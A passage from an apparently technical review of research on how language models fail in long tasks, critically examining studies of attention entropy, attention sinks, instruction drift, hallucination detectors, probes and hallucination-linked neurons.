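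The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not show this self-conditioning, even when every previous answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct answers over likely continuations. Another is that they may have worked out each turn afresh, since they received no reasoning traces from earlier turns and did not refer back to their earlier answers. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

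The running-total task always gives complete instructions, which may explain why reasoning helped there but not in the conversation experiments, where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got lost as badly as other models. Reasoning before each answer may prevent a model from repeating a pattern of errors without stopping it from making assumptions about missing information.

Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, using reasoning, could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. These limits apply to very simple steps, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, where steps vary in difficulty and several plans may be correct.

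### Running a simulated business

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson tested agents, models that act over many steps, by having them run a simulated vending machine. The individual jobs were simple, but performance often got worse over long runs. *AutoVend* (2026) reports that a later version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year, and cautions that it is hard to tell from the final results why an agent failed.

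One possible cause is that the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, fills up. An agent might then lose the record of an order. But it could also misread a delivery date long before the window is full and base later decisions on that error. Performance could decline over time in either case. To link breakdowns to a full window, researchers would have to compare when the window fills with when the breakdown begins in each run, and ideally repeat the runs with windows of different sizes.

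### Long outputs and the novel that decays

A short prompt can also ask for a very long text. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for novels, diaries, code libraries and other documents with 5 to 500 sections. They ran each request five times, so differences between the outputs could not come from the instructions. They call the variation in length "length volatility" and measure it as the standard deviation of the length divided by the mean.

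The target for a 100-chapter story was about 20,000 words. LongWriter-8B, a model trained to write long texts, averaged 6,320 words with a volatility of 45.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a volatility of 1.9% because it wrote about 176 words each time. Low volatility can therefore mean that a model fails consistently. When He and colleagues asked for more than 50 sections, no model completed the task.

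Some outputs stopped early, and one jumped from chapter 10 to chapter 40. Another, a novel about a woman who finds a mysterious stone by the sea, read normally for its first 18 chapters. In chapters 19 and 20, the sentences became ungrammatical strings of loosely related words. Chapter 21 ended in a loop, repeating phrases such as "greatly esteemed" and "highly revered" over and over.

He and colleagues attribute this breakdown to "attention collapse", though they measured attention in other examples. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B write diaries with a required 40 entries, and tracked the average attention from each new token to the parts of the prompt that stated the requirements. Attention peaked whenever a new section began. In the 3B model's run, it fell to nearly zero after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. In the 7B model's run, an unusually large peak at around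 token 750 came just before the model skipped to the last entry.

They present no such measurement for the novel. They infer its attention collapse from the same repetitive text that the collapse is supposed to explain. Even in the diary run, they measure prompt-attention decay, not rank collapse or attention-entropy collapse. The measurement shows how much attention reached the instructions, but not how the rest was distributed.

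He and colleagues describe the attention evidence as correlational and mention other possible causes, such as a shortage of long texts in training. They also attribute early stopping to the context window filling up and pushing out the prompt. This explanation cannot account for one of their examples, in which Qwen2.5-7B stopped after 313 tokens.

Their remedy, GLoBo, changes the probabilities of output tokens to make the next section title more likely once the current section is long enough, and to prevent the model from ending the text before the last section. With GLoBo, the average length on the 100-section task was 15,651 words, and volatility was 14.02%. The abstract describes this as a 148% increase in length over the base model, but the figure matches the increase over LongWriter-8B. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 445 words.

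This success does not show that weak attention caused the original failures, since GLoBo does not alter attention directly. In a 40-entry diary written with GLoBo, attention to the requirements peaked at the start of every section. Starting a section may therefore make the model attend to the requirements. If so, looping could cause the missing peaks in a looping text, because a model that keeps repeating the same words never starts another section.

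## Measurements of attention

The diary experiment by He and colleagues did not show whether weak attention causes a failure or results from it, and this question affects most research on attention. Anyone with access to a model's internals can record its attention and plot it as an attention map, a grid that shows how much each token draws on each earlier one. Finding out whether the pattern affects what the model writes is much harder. Because a pattern may predict failures without causing them, the most informative experiments change the attention while keeping the prompt the same.

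### Entropy collapse during training

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked attention entropy while training image, speech and text models in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. They computed the entropy of each token's attention weights and averaged it over tokens, heads and examples. The average often dropped sharply as training became unstable, with the loss (the error that training should reduce) oscillating or growing out of control. When they doubled an image classifier's learning rate, which makes each training step larger, entropy fell to nearly zero and training failed.

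They also proved a lower bound on attention entropy. It depends on the spectral norms of two matrices, one holding the combined query and key weights and the other holding the products between token vectors. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. As the product of the two norms grows, the lowest possible entropy falls roughly exponentially. For a text of 1,000 tokens, where the maximum entropy is about 10 bits, the bound is 9.2 bits when the product is 5, 0.69 bits at 10, and 0.00006 bits at 20. Entropy can therefore collapse quickly once the weights start to grow, although a model with large weights may stay well above the bound.

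Entropy reaches this minimum when one token's score exceeds all the others by the same large gap. A large gap also protects a head from attention dispersion in a long text, so it is not a defect in itself.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix *W* with

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

where σ(*W*) is the spectral norm of *W* and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. If a matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 5, dividing it by 5 reduces that factor to 1, and from then on γ alone controls it. The model can still represent everything it could before, but the norm can no longer grow quickly just because the matrix is large. Keeping the norm fixed at 1, without γ, restricts the model too much. An image classifier trained that way reached 69.8% accuracy on the ImageNet test, compared with 82.2% for σReparam.

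σReparam made training much more reliable. A standard image model failed to train with seven of eight combinations of settings, but trained successfully with all eight when σReparam was used. The next table shows how many of three runs failed for translation models of different depths. DeepNorm, an existing method, stabilises deep models by rescaling their skip connections.

| Layers in each half of the model | Standard | Standard with σReparam | DeepNorm | DeepNorm with σReparam |
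|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Stable training did not always produce better translations. At 100 layers, the models with DeepNorm and σReparam scored 28.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while the one successful run with DeepNorm alone scored 29.2.

To test whether low entropy causes instability, Zhai and colleagues multiplied all attention scores in an image model by ten partway through training. For four tokens with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, this would cut the entropy from 1.83 bits to 0.002. When they made the change after 10 passes through the data, entropy dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. When they made it after 50 passes, entropy dropped less and the model recovered, though it ended up less accurate than an unaltered model.

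The experiment suggests that forcing entropy down can destabilise training. But multiplying the scores also changes how strongly the model reacts to each training step, which could cause instability by itself. The success of σReparam is also ambiguous evidence, because in the image models it altered every linear layer, not only those that compute attention. Zhai and colleagues describe the causal relationship as unclear.

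None of this is evidence of a collapse in a finished model, since developers do not normally release a model from a run that diverged. Low entropy in a released model can also be normal, since entropy fell steadily even during successful training with σReparam. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) found that entropy in OPT-1.3B, a working language model, fell from about 5.6 bits in the first layer to 1.1 bits near the end. A low reading is therefore hard to interpret without normal values for the same layer of the same model.

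### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are one reason why working models can have low attention entropy. In many heads, most tokens direct most of their attention to the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received more than 80% of the attention, on average, in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

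These percentages are shares of heads, not of attention. According to the paper's introduction, almost 80% of attention in the 405B model goes to the first token, but the share of heads implies only that the average is at least 62% (0.78 × 0.8).

*Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* classes the pattern in which every token attends only to the first token as malignant, but in a working model, a head with this pattern may be inactive. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing, but it can produce a small output by attending to a token whose value vector is very short. Suppose the first token has a value vector of length 0.1 and receives 95% of the attention, while the other tokens have value vectors of length 10 and share the remaining 5%. The head's output then has a length of at most 0.1 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.05, or about 0.6, compared with 10 if the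 head gave all its attention to one of the other tokens.

Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. In their example, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

They argue that sinks are useful because they slow over-mixing, in which repeated attention blends the tokens' vectors until they are hard to tell apart. Rank collapse is an extreme form of this. A head that gives most of its weight to the first token leaves little for mixing the others, and these small weights multiply along each route that information takes through the layers. In one test, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B and tracked how far the difference spread to other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed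 the start marker.

That comparison has a weakness, because removing the marker can disrupt a model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always first. When they removed it, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to 0.05%, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The extra spread of information in Gemma could therefore be part of a general breakdown. A model trained without a fixed marker still formed sinks at the first token and had a normal loss of 2.70, so the marker itself is not essential.

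Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, split into sequences of different lengths. Models trained on sequences of 128 tokens formed almost no attention sinks, and models trained on longer ones formed many more. They had predicted this because longer sequences give more opportunity for information to mix between tokens. Larger Llama models also have a larger share of sink heads, which fits this explanation, although those models differ in more than size.

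A strong sink is therefore not in itself a sign of failure, but sinks may still create weaknesses on unusual inputs. Barbero and colleagues cite *Interpreting the repeated token phenomenon in large language models* (Itay Yona et al., 2025) as linking sinks to security vulnerabilities.

### Attention to instructions in a conversation

Because a sink can hold so much attention, it complicates any measurement of how much the prompt receives. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential measurement of this kind. The paper studies instruction drift, in which a chatbot gradually stops following its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation).

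Researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the other's message with a set question and scored the reply with a short program. If the instruction was to answer in French, for instance, the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own instructions less and less as the rounds went on, and began to follow the other copy's.

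Li and colleagues then looked for prompt-attention decay by adding up the attention the model gave the system prompt as it generated each token. The system prompt's share stayed almost constant while the chatbot was writing a reply and dropped sharply between one reply and the next. If attention were spread evenly, the share would fall gradually as the conversation grew, no matter who had written the text. A 50-token system prompt would receive 10% of the attention at 500 tokens and 5% at 1,000. Li and colleagues suggest that the share drops between replies because the other speaker's messages introduce unfamiliar content, whereas the model's own text stays close to what is already there. They support this with a proof for a simplified transformer.

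The evidence linking this decay to the drift is weak. Li and colleagues measured drift in the 70B model and GPT-3.5, but they plotted attention for only one head of Llama 2 7B, in 12 conversations. As written, their formula also includes attention to the first token of the sequence, where sinks usually form, so some of the measured share may be unrelated to the instructions. They claim only that the decay and the drift occur together.

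Li and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, provides better evidence that attention matters. It raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1 and scales down all other attention to compensate. With a power of 0.5, a share of 4% becomes √0.04, or 20%. They tested it on Llama 2 70B against two alternatives, repeating the system prompt and amplifying its effect on the output probabilities. They compared the methods at settings that caused the same loss of accuracy on the MMLU exams. On average, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as the alternatives did, though repeating the prompt worked better late in the conversation.

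This shows that attention to the system prompt can influence whether a model obeys it. Attention decay may still not have caused the original drift, because extra attention might strengthen an instruction no matter what had weakened it. The test also used only five system prompts.

### Lookback ratios as a detector of hallucination

Attention can be useful for detecting failures even when its causal role is uncertain. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used it to find what they call contextual hallucinations, which are intrinsic hallucinations in the terms used here. For each head, they compared attention to the supplied text with attention to the text that the model had already written:

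$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{context}} + \bar{a}_{\text{new}}}$$

Each $\bar{a}$ is an average weight per token. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, the model has written 20, and a head gives 60% of its attention to the prompt and 40% to the new text. The averages are 0.6/100 = 0.006 and 0.4/20 = 0.02, so the ratio is 0.006/0.026, or about 0.23. The ratio is low even though most of the attention goes to the prompt, because the average new token receives more than three times as much attention as the average prompt token. Uniform attention gives a ratio of 0.5 at any length, so the ratio does not fall merely because the output grows.

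A sink can also distort this number. If a sink at the start of the prompt accounts for 50 of the 60 percentage points, the other 99 prompt tokens average about 0.001, and the ratio without the sink would be about 0.05.

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each token it generates has 1,024 lookback ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a passage and trained a linear classifier on these averages to predict whether the passage contained a hallucination. The training examples were the model's summaries and answers to questions about documents. GPT-4o labelled the unsupported parts, and its labels agreed with human judgements in 97% of a small sample.

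The table gives AUROC values for this detector and for one trained on the model's hidden states at layer 28. In the middle two columns, the detectors classified passages that were entirely sound or entirely hallucinated. In the last two, they classified windows of eight tokens that could contain both sound and hallucinated text.

| Trained on → tested on | Lookback, marked passages | Hidden states, marked passages | Lookback, windows | Hidden states, windows |
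|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Summaries → summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Questions → summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

Neither detector was consistently better on marked passages. Testing on windows is closer to real use, because marked passages require someone to have already located the hallucination. On windows, the hidden-state detector did much better on the task it was trained on. The lookback-ratio detector did better on a new task, but its AUROC of 0.66 is still too low to rely on.

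In some heads a high lookback ratio made a passage more likely to be sound, but in others a low ratio did, so the results do not support the simple explanation that a model hallucinates because it stops attending to the prompt. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the first group ties the output to the prompt and the second keeps the output consistent with itself. When they used only the 100 heads that most strongly favoured attention to the prompt, the AUROC for detecting errors in summaries fell from 0.853 to 0.754. With the 100 heads that most strongly favoured attention to new text, it fell to 0.744. *LEMON* (2026), which still uses these ratios as a point of reference, describes hallucination as more likely when a token attends mainly to earlier output, but this omits the heads in which the opposite is true.

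Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to improve the model's output. The model generated eight candidates for the next eight tokens, and the detector chose the one least likely to contain a hallucination. On a set of news summaries, the share without errors rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Because the method selects among candidates without changing the attention mechanism, this result shows that lookback ratios can help identify errors, but not that poor attention causes them.

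When transferred to the larger Llama 2 13B, the detector performed worse than one trained directly on that model. Using a statistical mapping between the two models' heads, the transferred detector scored 0.735 on summaries and 0.782 on questions, while the directly trained one scored about 0.84 on both.

### Searching a million tokens

A model can also give the wrong answer even when some of its attention heads have found the right evidence. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to search a collection of documents held entirely in its prompt. Each document has a random four-digit code, and the model has to output the code of the document that answers a query. They trained the model on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or roughly a million tokens.

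The test of whether attention had found the right document used the highest attention score, before the softmax, of any token in each document. The right document had to rank first in at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19, where the model begins to settle on its answer. The results cover 400 web search queries from the MS MARCO collection, except for the last column, which covers 100 of them.

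| Documents in the prompt | Correct code in the output | Right document ranked first by at least one head | Size of its contribution relative to the layer's attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 98% | 0.91 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 51% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 33% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% | 0.01 |

With 5,000 documents, at least one head ranked the right document first for 33% of the queries, but the model gave the right code for only 18.8%. So for at least 14% of the queries, a head ranked the right document first and the model still gave the wrong code. Random rankings by 16 heads would put the right document first for no more than 0.3% of queries, so chance can't explain the difference. The values in the third column come from the paper's text, but its results table gives 96–100% at every size for what it labels as the same measure, which contradicts the decline described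 in the text.

Success in at least one head is a generous standard, however, because the model has no signal for which head is right for a particular query. When Gollapudi and colleagues summed the scores from all 16 heads, the right document ranked first for only 6% of queries at 5,000 documents, a smaller share than the model answered correctly.

The softmax explains how a document can rank first and still have little influence. If each document were a single token and the right one scored 5 points higher than every other, it would receive 23% of the attention among 500 documents but only 1.5% among 10,000. The last column of the table shows the consequence in the trained model, where the right document's contribution almost vanished while the layer's total attention output shrank by only about a third. Later layers therefore received a vector of similar size that consisted almost entirely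 of information from wrong documents.

This is attention dispersion in a working system. Larger position numbers cannot explain it, because Gollapudi and colleagues restarted the numbering with each document and kept the query at a fixed position, so adding documents did not increase the position numbers. Larger position numbers might still explain the losses that Du and colleagues found with masked filler.

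They tested their explanation by reducing the competition for attention. At layer 16, they selected the 256 documents with the highest attention scores, and from layer 17 onwards the model could attend only to those. With 10,000 documents in the prompt, this raised the share of correct codes from 0.2% to 18.8%. They also trained a version that multiplies its attention scores by a factor that grows with the number of documents, which raised the share to roughly 17%. A conventional search model built from the same base reached 20.2%. These results are good evidence that this competition caused much of the failure, at least in this model.

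The same pattern of dispersion appeared in a second, even smaller model with 360 million parameters. The score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash also fell, from 95.0% with 500 documents in the collection to 16.2% with 10,000, but outsiders cannot inspect its attention, so the cause may be different.

### Raising attention to chosen tokens

Dangal and Shakya investigated whether the decline of attention over short distances harms a model. They averaged attention weights over all heads and layers in several small models and found that a token 80 positions back received 82–92% less attention than one 5 positions back. They acknowledged that some of the decline is arithmetic, since the weights must sum to 1 over a growing number of tokens.

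In their main experiment, Dangal and Shakya added a fixed bonus to the attention scores of all function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation), in all heads and layers. These tokens might collect information from nearby words and pass it on, in which case extra attention to them should help a model use earlier text. The largest bonus raised average attention to function tokens by 16–24%, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B.

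The extra attention mostly made no difference. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at distances of 10–30 tokens and slightly worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama 3.2 3B did worse, by up to 5 percentage points. This result is doubtful because it comes from only two runs with different random samples, and the largest drop came with the smallest bonus tested.

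From these results, Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does and does not determine it. The experiment has several limits:

- The largest model had about 3 billion parameters, and all were base models without post-training.
- For both Llama models, the main experiment used only two random samples.
- Dangal and Shakya confirmed the change in attention only for tokens 5 positions back. At 40–90 positions, where an improvement would matter most, they did not check whether the bonus had worked.
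- The bonus was the same in every head, so a benefit in some heads could have cancelled out harm in others.

Dangal and Shakya also argue that how fast attention declines does not predict how well a model retrieves information. In their test, the prompt contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. Chance performance was 25%. They rely mainly on the comparison between Llama and OPT, which they describe as the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict, but their own figures do not support this description.

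| Model | Fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens back | Correct at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Across the three models, the less attention fell, the better the model did, as one would expect if the decline mattered. The models also differ in size, training and design, so this comparison can neither establish a relationship nor rule one out. Llama and OPT became more accurate as the target moved further away, even though attention declined, which better supports Dangal and Shakya's conclusion. But the test also changed the spacing between the facts, so this evidence is weak too.

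Adding new function tokens gave a different result from boosting existing ones. GPT-2's probability for the correct word 80 tokens later fell by 0.007 when Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at approximate clause boundaries, and by 0.029 when they inserted random content words. They infer that a function token helps through the information it gathers in its hidden state rather than through the attention it receives. But they put the random words in random places, so the position of the commas may explain part of the difference. They also overlook that the bonus they gave existing tokens applied in every layer and so changed the hidden states too.

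### Whether attention explains behaviour

These experiments are part of an older dispute, which Dangal and Shakya summarise. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that changing a text classifier's attention often had little effect on its prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this does not fully rule out attention as an explanation. Their reply is reasonable, because a model may have used one attention pattern to reach an answer even if another pattern would have led to the same answer. But an observer cannot tell from the pattern alone whether the answer depended on it.

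An attention weight can overstate a token's influence because the weight is multiplied by the token's value vector before the result reaches the next layer. A sink can therefore receive most of the attention and contribute almost nothing. Gollapudi and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the right document's contribution after the multiplication. The same correction would make many other attention measurements more informative.

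An attention weight can also understate a token's influence. Once a model has written "12 − 3 = 9" for the customer who returned three boxes, the token "9" already includes the information needed from the line about the return. Later steps could give that line no attention and still arrive at £180. A low lookback ratio would then be harmless, which may be why a low ratio signals sound output in some heads.

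Interventions on attention have produced mixed results that do not necessarily conflict. Extra attention to a system prompt made a model follow it more closely, and removing most of the competing documents restored much of a model's ability to search. In both cases the favoured tokens contained what the task required. Extra attention to every "of" and comma gave no such benefit, perhaps because those tokens held little that the model was not already using. This null result is evidence against using average attention as a general measure of how well a model uses its context, but it does not show that attention is irrelevant to behaviour.

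Some systems save memory by deleting tokens that have received little attention. Dangal and Shakya warn that this could remove information the model still needs. Their experiment is too limited to show how often that happens, but the concern is sound in principle, because a line that receives little attention at one step may be essential at a later one.

Low attention to the return line in an attention map is therefore only a possible explanation for the wrong bill of £240. To test it, a researcher could increase attention to that line without changing the prompt and see whether the answer becomes £180. As a control, the researcher could increase attention to an irrelevant line by the same amount. If only the first change corrects the bill, attention to the return line can affect the answer. The original fault could still be elsewhere, because the extra attention may compensate for a later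 layer that uses the line's information badly.

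## Hidden states, neurons and the detectors built on them

Hidden states combine the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, so they may reveal failures that don't appear in an attention map. Researchers use them to predict whether an answer is wrong, and sometimes alter them to see whether the answer changes.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states, such as whether a response contains a hallucination. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state *h* by a learned weight, adds a constant *b* and turns the total into a probability:

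$$P(\text{hallucination}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but suppose one has only two, 2 and −1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and the constant is −0.3. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, which gives a probability of about 0.69.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained probes on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked unsupported words. They ran a language model over the documents, the question and the response, and averaged the hidden states of all response tokens at one middle layer into a single vector. They chose the probe weights that best reproduced the human labels and tested the probe on 2,700 other responses.

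The separate test matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. With hidden states from Qwen2.5 14B, a probe fitted to all 5,120 entries of each vector had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training examples but only 0.801 on the test. Compressing each vector to 512 entries before fitting raised the test result to 0.894. The choice of layer and tokens also mattered. In a smaller comparison with the same model, averaging the hidden states over the response gave an AUROC of 0.803 at a middle layer and 0.736 at the final layer, while the best result from the second-last token alone was 0.703.

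A good test score does not show what the probe has picked up. The number of tokens in a response alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.664, so Rathmayr and colleagues compared responses of similar length. This lowered the probe's AUROC only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. Differences between the models that wrote the responses mattered more. Their hallucination rates ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%, so a probe could raise its score by recognising a model's style. When the researchers scored each model's responses separately and averaged the results, the AUROC was 0.857.

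A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe reads. For example, a hidden state might encode that a name is rare, and errors might be common after rare names, without that encoding causing the errors. As with attention, testing for a cause requires changing the signal and comparing the result with a control. The test also has to measure the outcome named in the claim. Showing that a change makes a model agree with its user more often does not establish that the change makes the model fabricate more facts.

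### Recognising a name

The best-known causal account of extrinsic hallucination is about names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) used sparse autoencoders to study Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, and many are active only for one recognisable kind of content. The paper found some features that were active for sports players, films, songs and cities that the model had facts about, and others that were active for unfamiliar ones.

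When the researchers strengthened an "unknown entity" feature, the chat model refused to answer questions about entities it knew. When they strengthened a "known entity" feature, it answered questions about unfamiliar entities with invented facts. They had found these features in the base model, so post-training may teach a model to refuse by building on a signal that already exists.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the paper, features that lead the model to decline are active by default when a user asks a question, and "known entity" features suppress them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model answered that he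 plays chess.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, because the familiar name can still suppress the refusal. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. A similar failure might explain why GPT-4o accepted so many of the invented species names in HalluLens, which combined words from real names, but outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4o to check.

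These interventions are good evidence that recognition can determine whether a model answers or declines, but weaker evidence about which wrong answer it gives. Anthropic's diagrams also come from a simplified replacement for the real model, and its researchers gained satisfying insight from them for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The account also does not cover most intrinsic hallucinations, such as billing a customer £240 instead of £180, which do not involve mistaking an unfamiliar name for a familiar one.

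### The search for hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucination. A neuron here is one entry of the intermediate vector that a feed-forward network computes before its output.

To find these neurons, they asked a model each question in a trivia collection, TriviaQA, ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without abstaining. For each neuron *j*, they measured

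$$c_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where *h* is the output of the feed-forward network and $h^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from that neuron. A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.2 to an output of length 10 scores 0.02. They averaged the scores over the tokens that stated the answer and trained a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty, which makes large weights costly and sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons", between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 in the models tested.

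The table compares the percentage accuracy of these classifiers with that of classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Trivia, H-neurons | Trivia, random | Invented names, H-neurons | Invented names, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
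| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

The table shows that the H-neurons of Llama-3.1-8B did worse than both random neurons and guessing on invented names. Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe the advantage of H-neurons over random neurons as consistent across all models and tests.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give up a correct answer when challenged and obey harmful instructions, though not with every increase. They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety.

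One of these tests, FaithEval, fits poorly with the claim about hallucination. The paper used it for misleading passages and treated higher accuracy as a worse result. But the correct answer in FaithEval is the one the passage states, so strengthening the neurons may have reduced intrinsic hallucination on that test.

Classifiers trained on the chat models also worked on the corresponding base models, and instruction tuning had changed the selected neurons relatively little. These results are consistent with the argument by Kalai and colleagues that hallucination begins in pretraining. They show that the signal was present before instruction tuning, but not that it produced the errors.

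### Do the neurons carry over to other subjects?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the procedure with a slightly different neuron score. Using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a classifier on each of six subjects and tested it on the other five. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on a different one. A classifier trained on trivia scored 0.634 on moral judgements, 0.604 on science and 0.510 on finding security flaws in code. Classifiers transferred better between law and science, scoring 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other.

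However, the subjects also differed in the kind of task. TriviaQA requires facts, while the finance task requires classifying a sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Vaddi and Vaddi count every wrong answer as a hallucination, although misjudging a sentence about company profits is not fabricating a fact. A classifier might also learn that a model is usually wrong when it chooses one particular option, a pattern that would help within that task but could easily be reversed in another. This might explain some of the results below 0.5, such as 0.210 for one model's code classifier on moral judgements. The experiment shows that a trivia detector is unsafe to use on other tasks, but it does not show that each subject has its own mechanism of hallucination.

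In their intervention, switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling the neurons' activity changed it by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant. This does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance, but "hallucination neurons" is a misleading name if changing the neurons doesn't affect the error rate.

### A signal without a unique location

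In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the neurons can be used to detect hallucinations and where they are located in two models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection held up, with AUROCs for Gemma of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions from web searches. Classifiers trained on one of these sets also beat chance on the other two, perhaps because all three ask for facts.

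The intervention results are harder to interpret. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each change.

| Model and questions | H-neurons off | No change | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% as confirmation of a causal effect beyond random baselines. However, their significance test compares the model with its H-neurons off to the unchanged model, not to the model with random neurons off. Switching off random neurons accounts for more than half of the drop. The drop is also odd, because switching off neurons that drive hallucination should not produce fewer correct answers. The model may have abstained more, which would lower accuracy because the scoring rule counts refusals as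 wrong. Accuracy alone cannot confirm this, and doubling the neurons' activations lowered accuracy too.

Their evidence about location is clearer. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selection. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and measured the overlap between each pair of selections as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. The average on trivia was 0.47, which for two selections of ten neurons means about six in common.

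They also refitted the classifier with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons instead of picking one. At most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the most important. Many other sets of neurons would therefore predict errors nearly as well, so a small set may predict errors without being where they arise.

### Errors inside a citation

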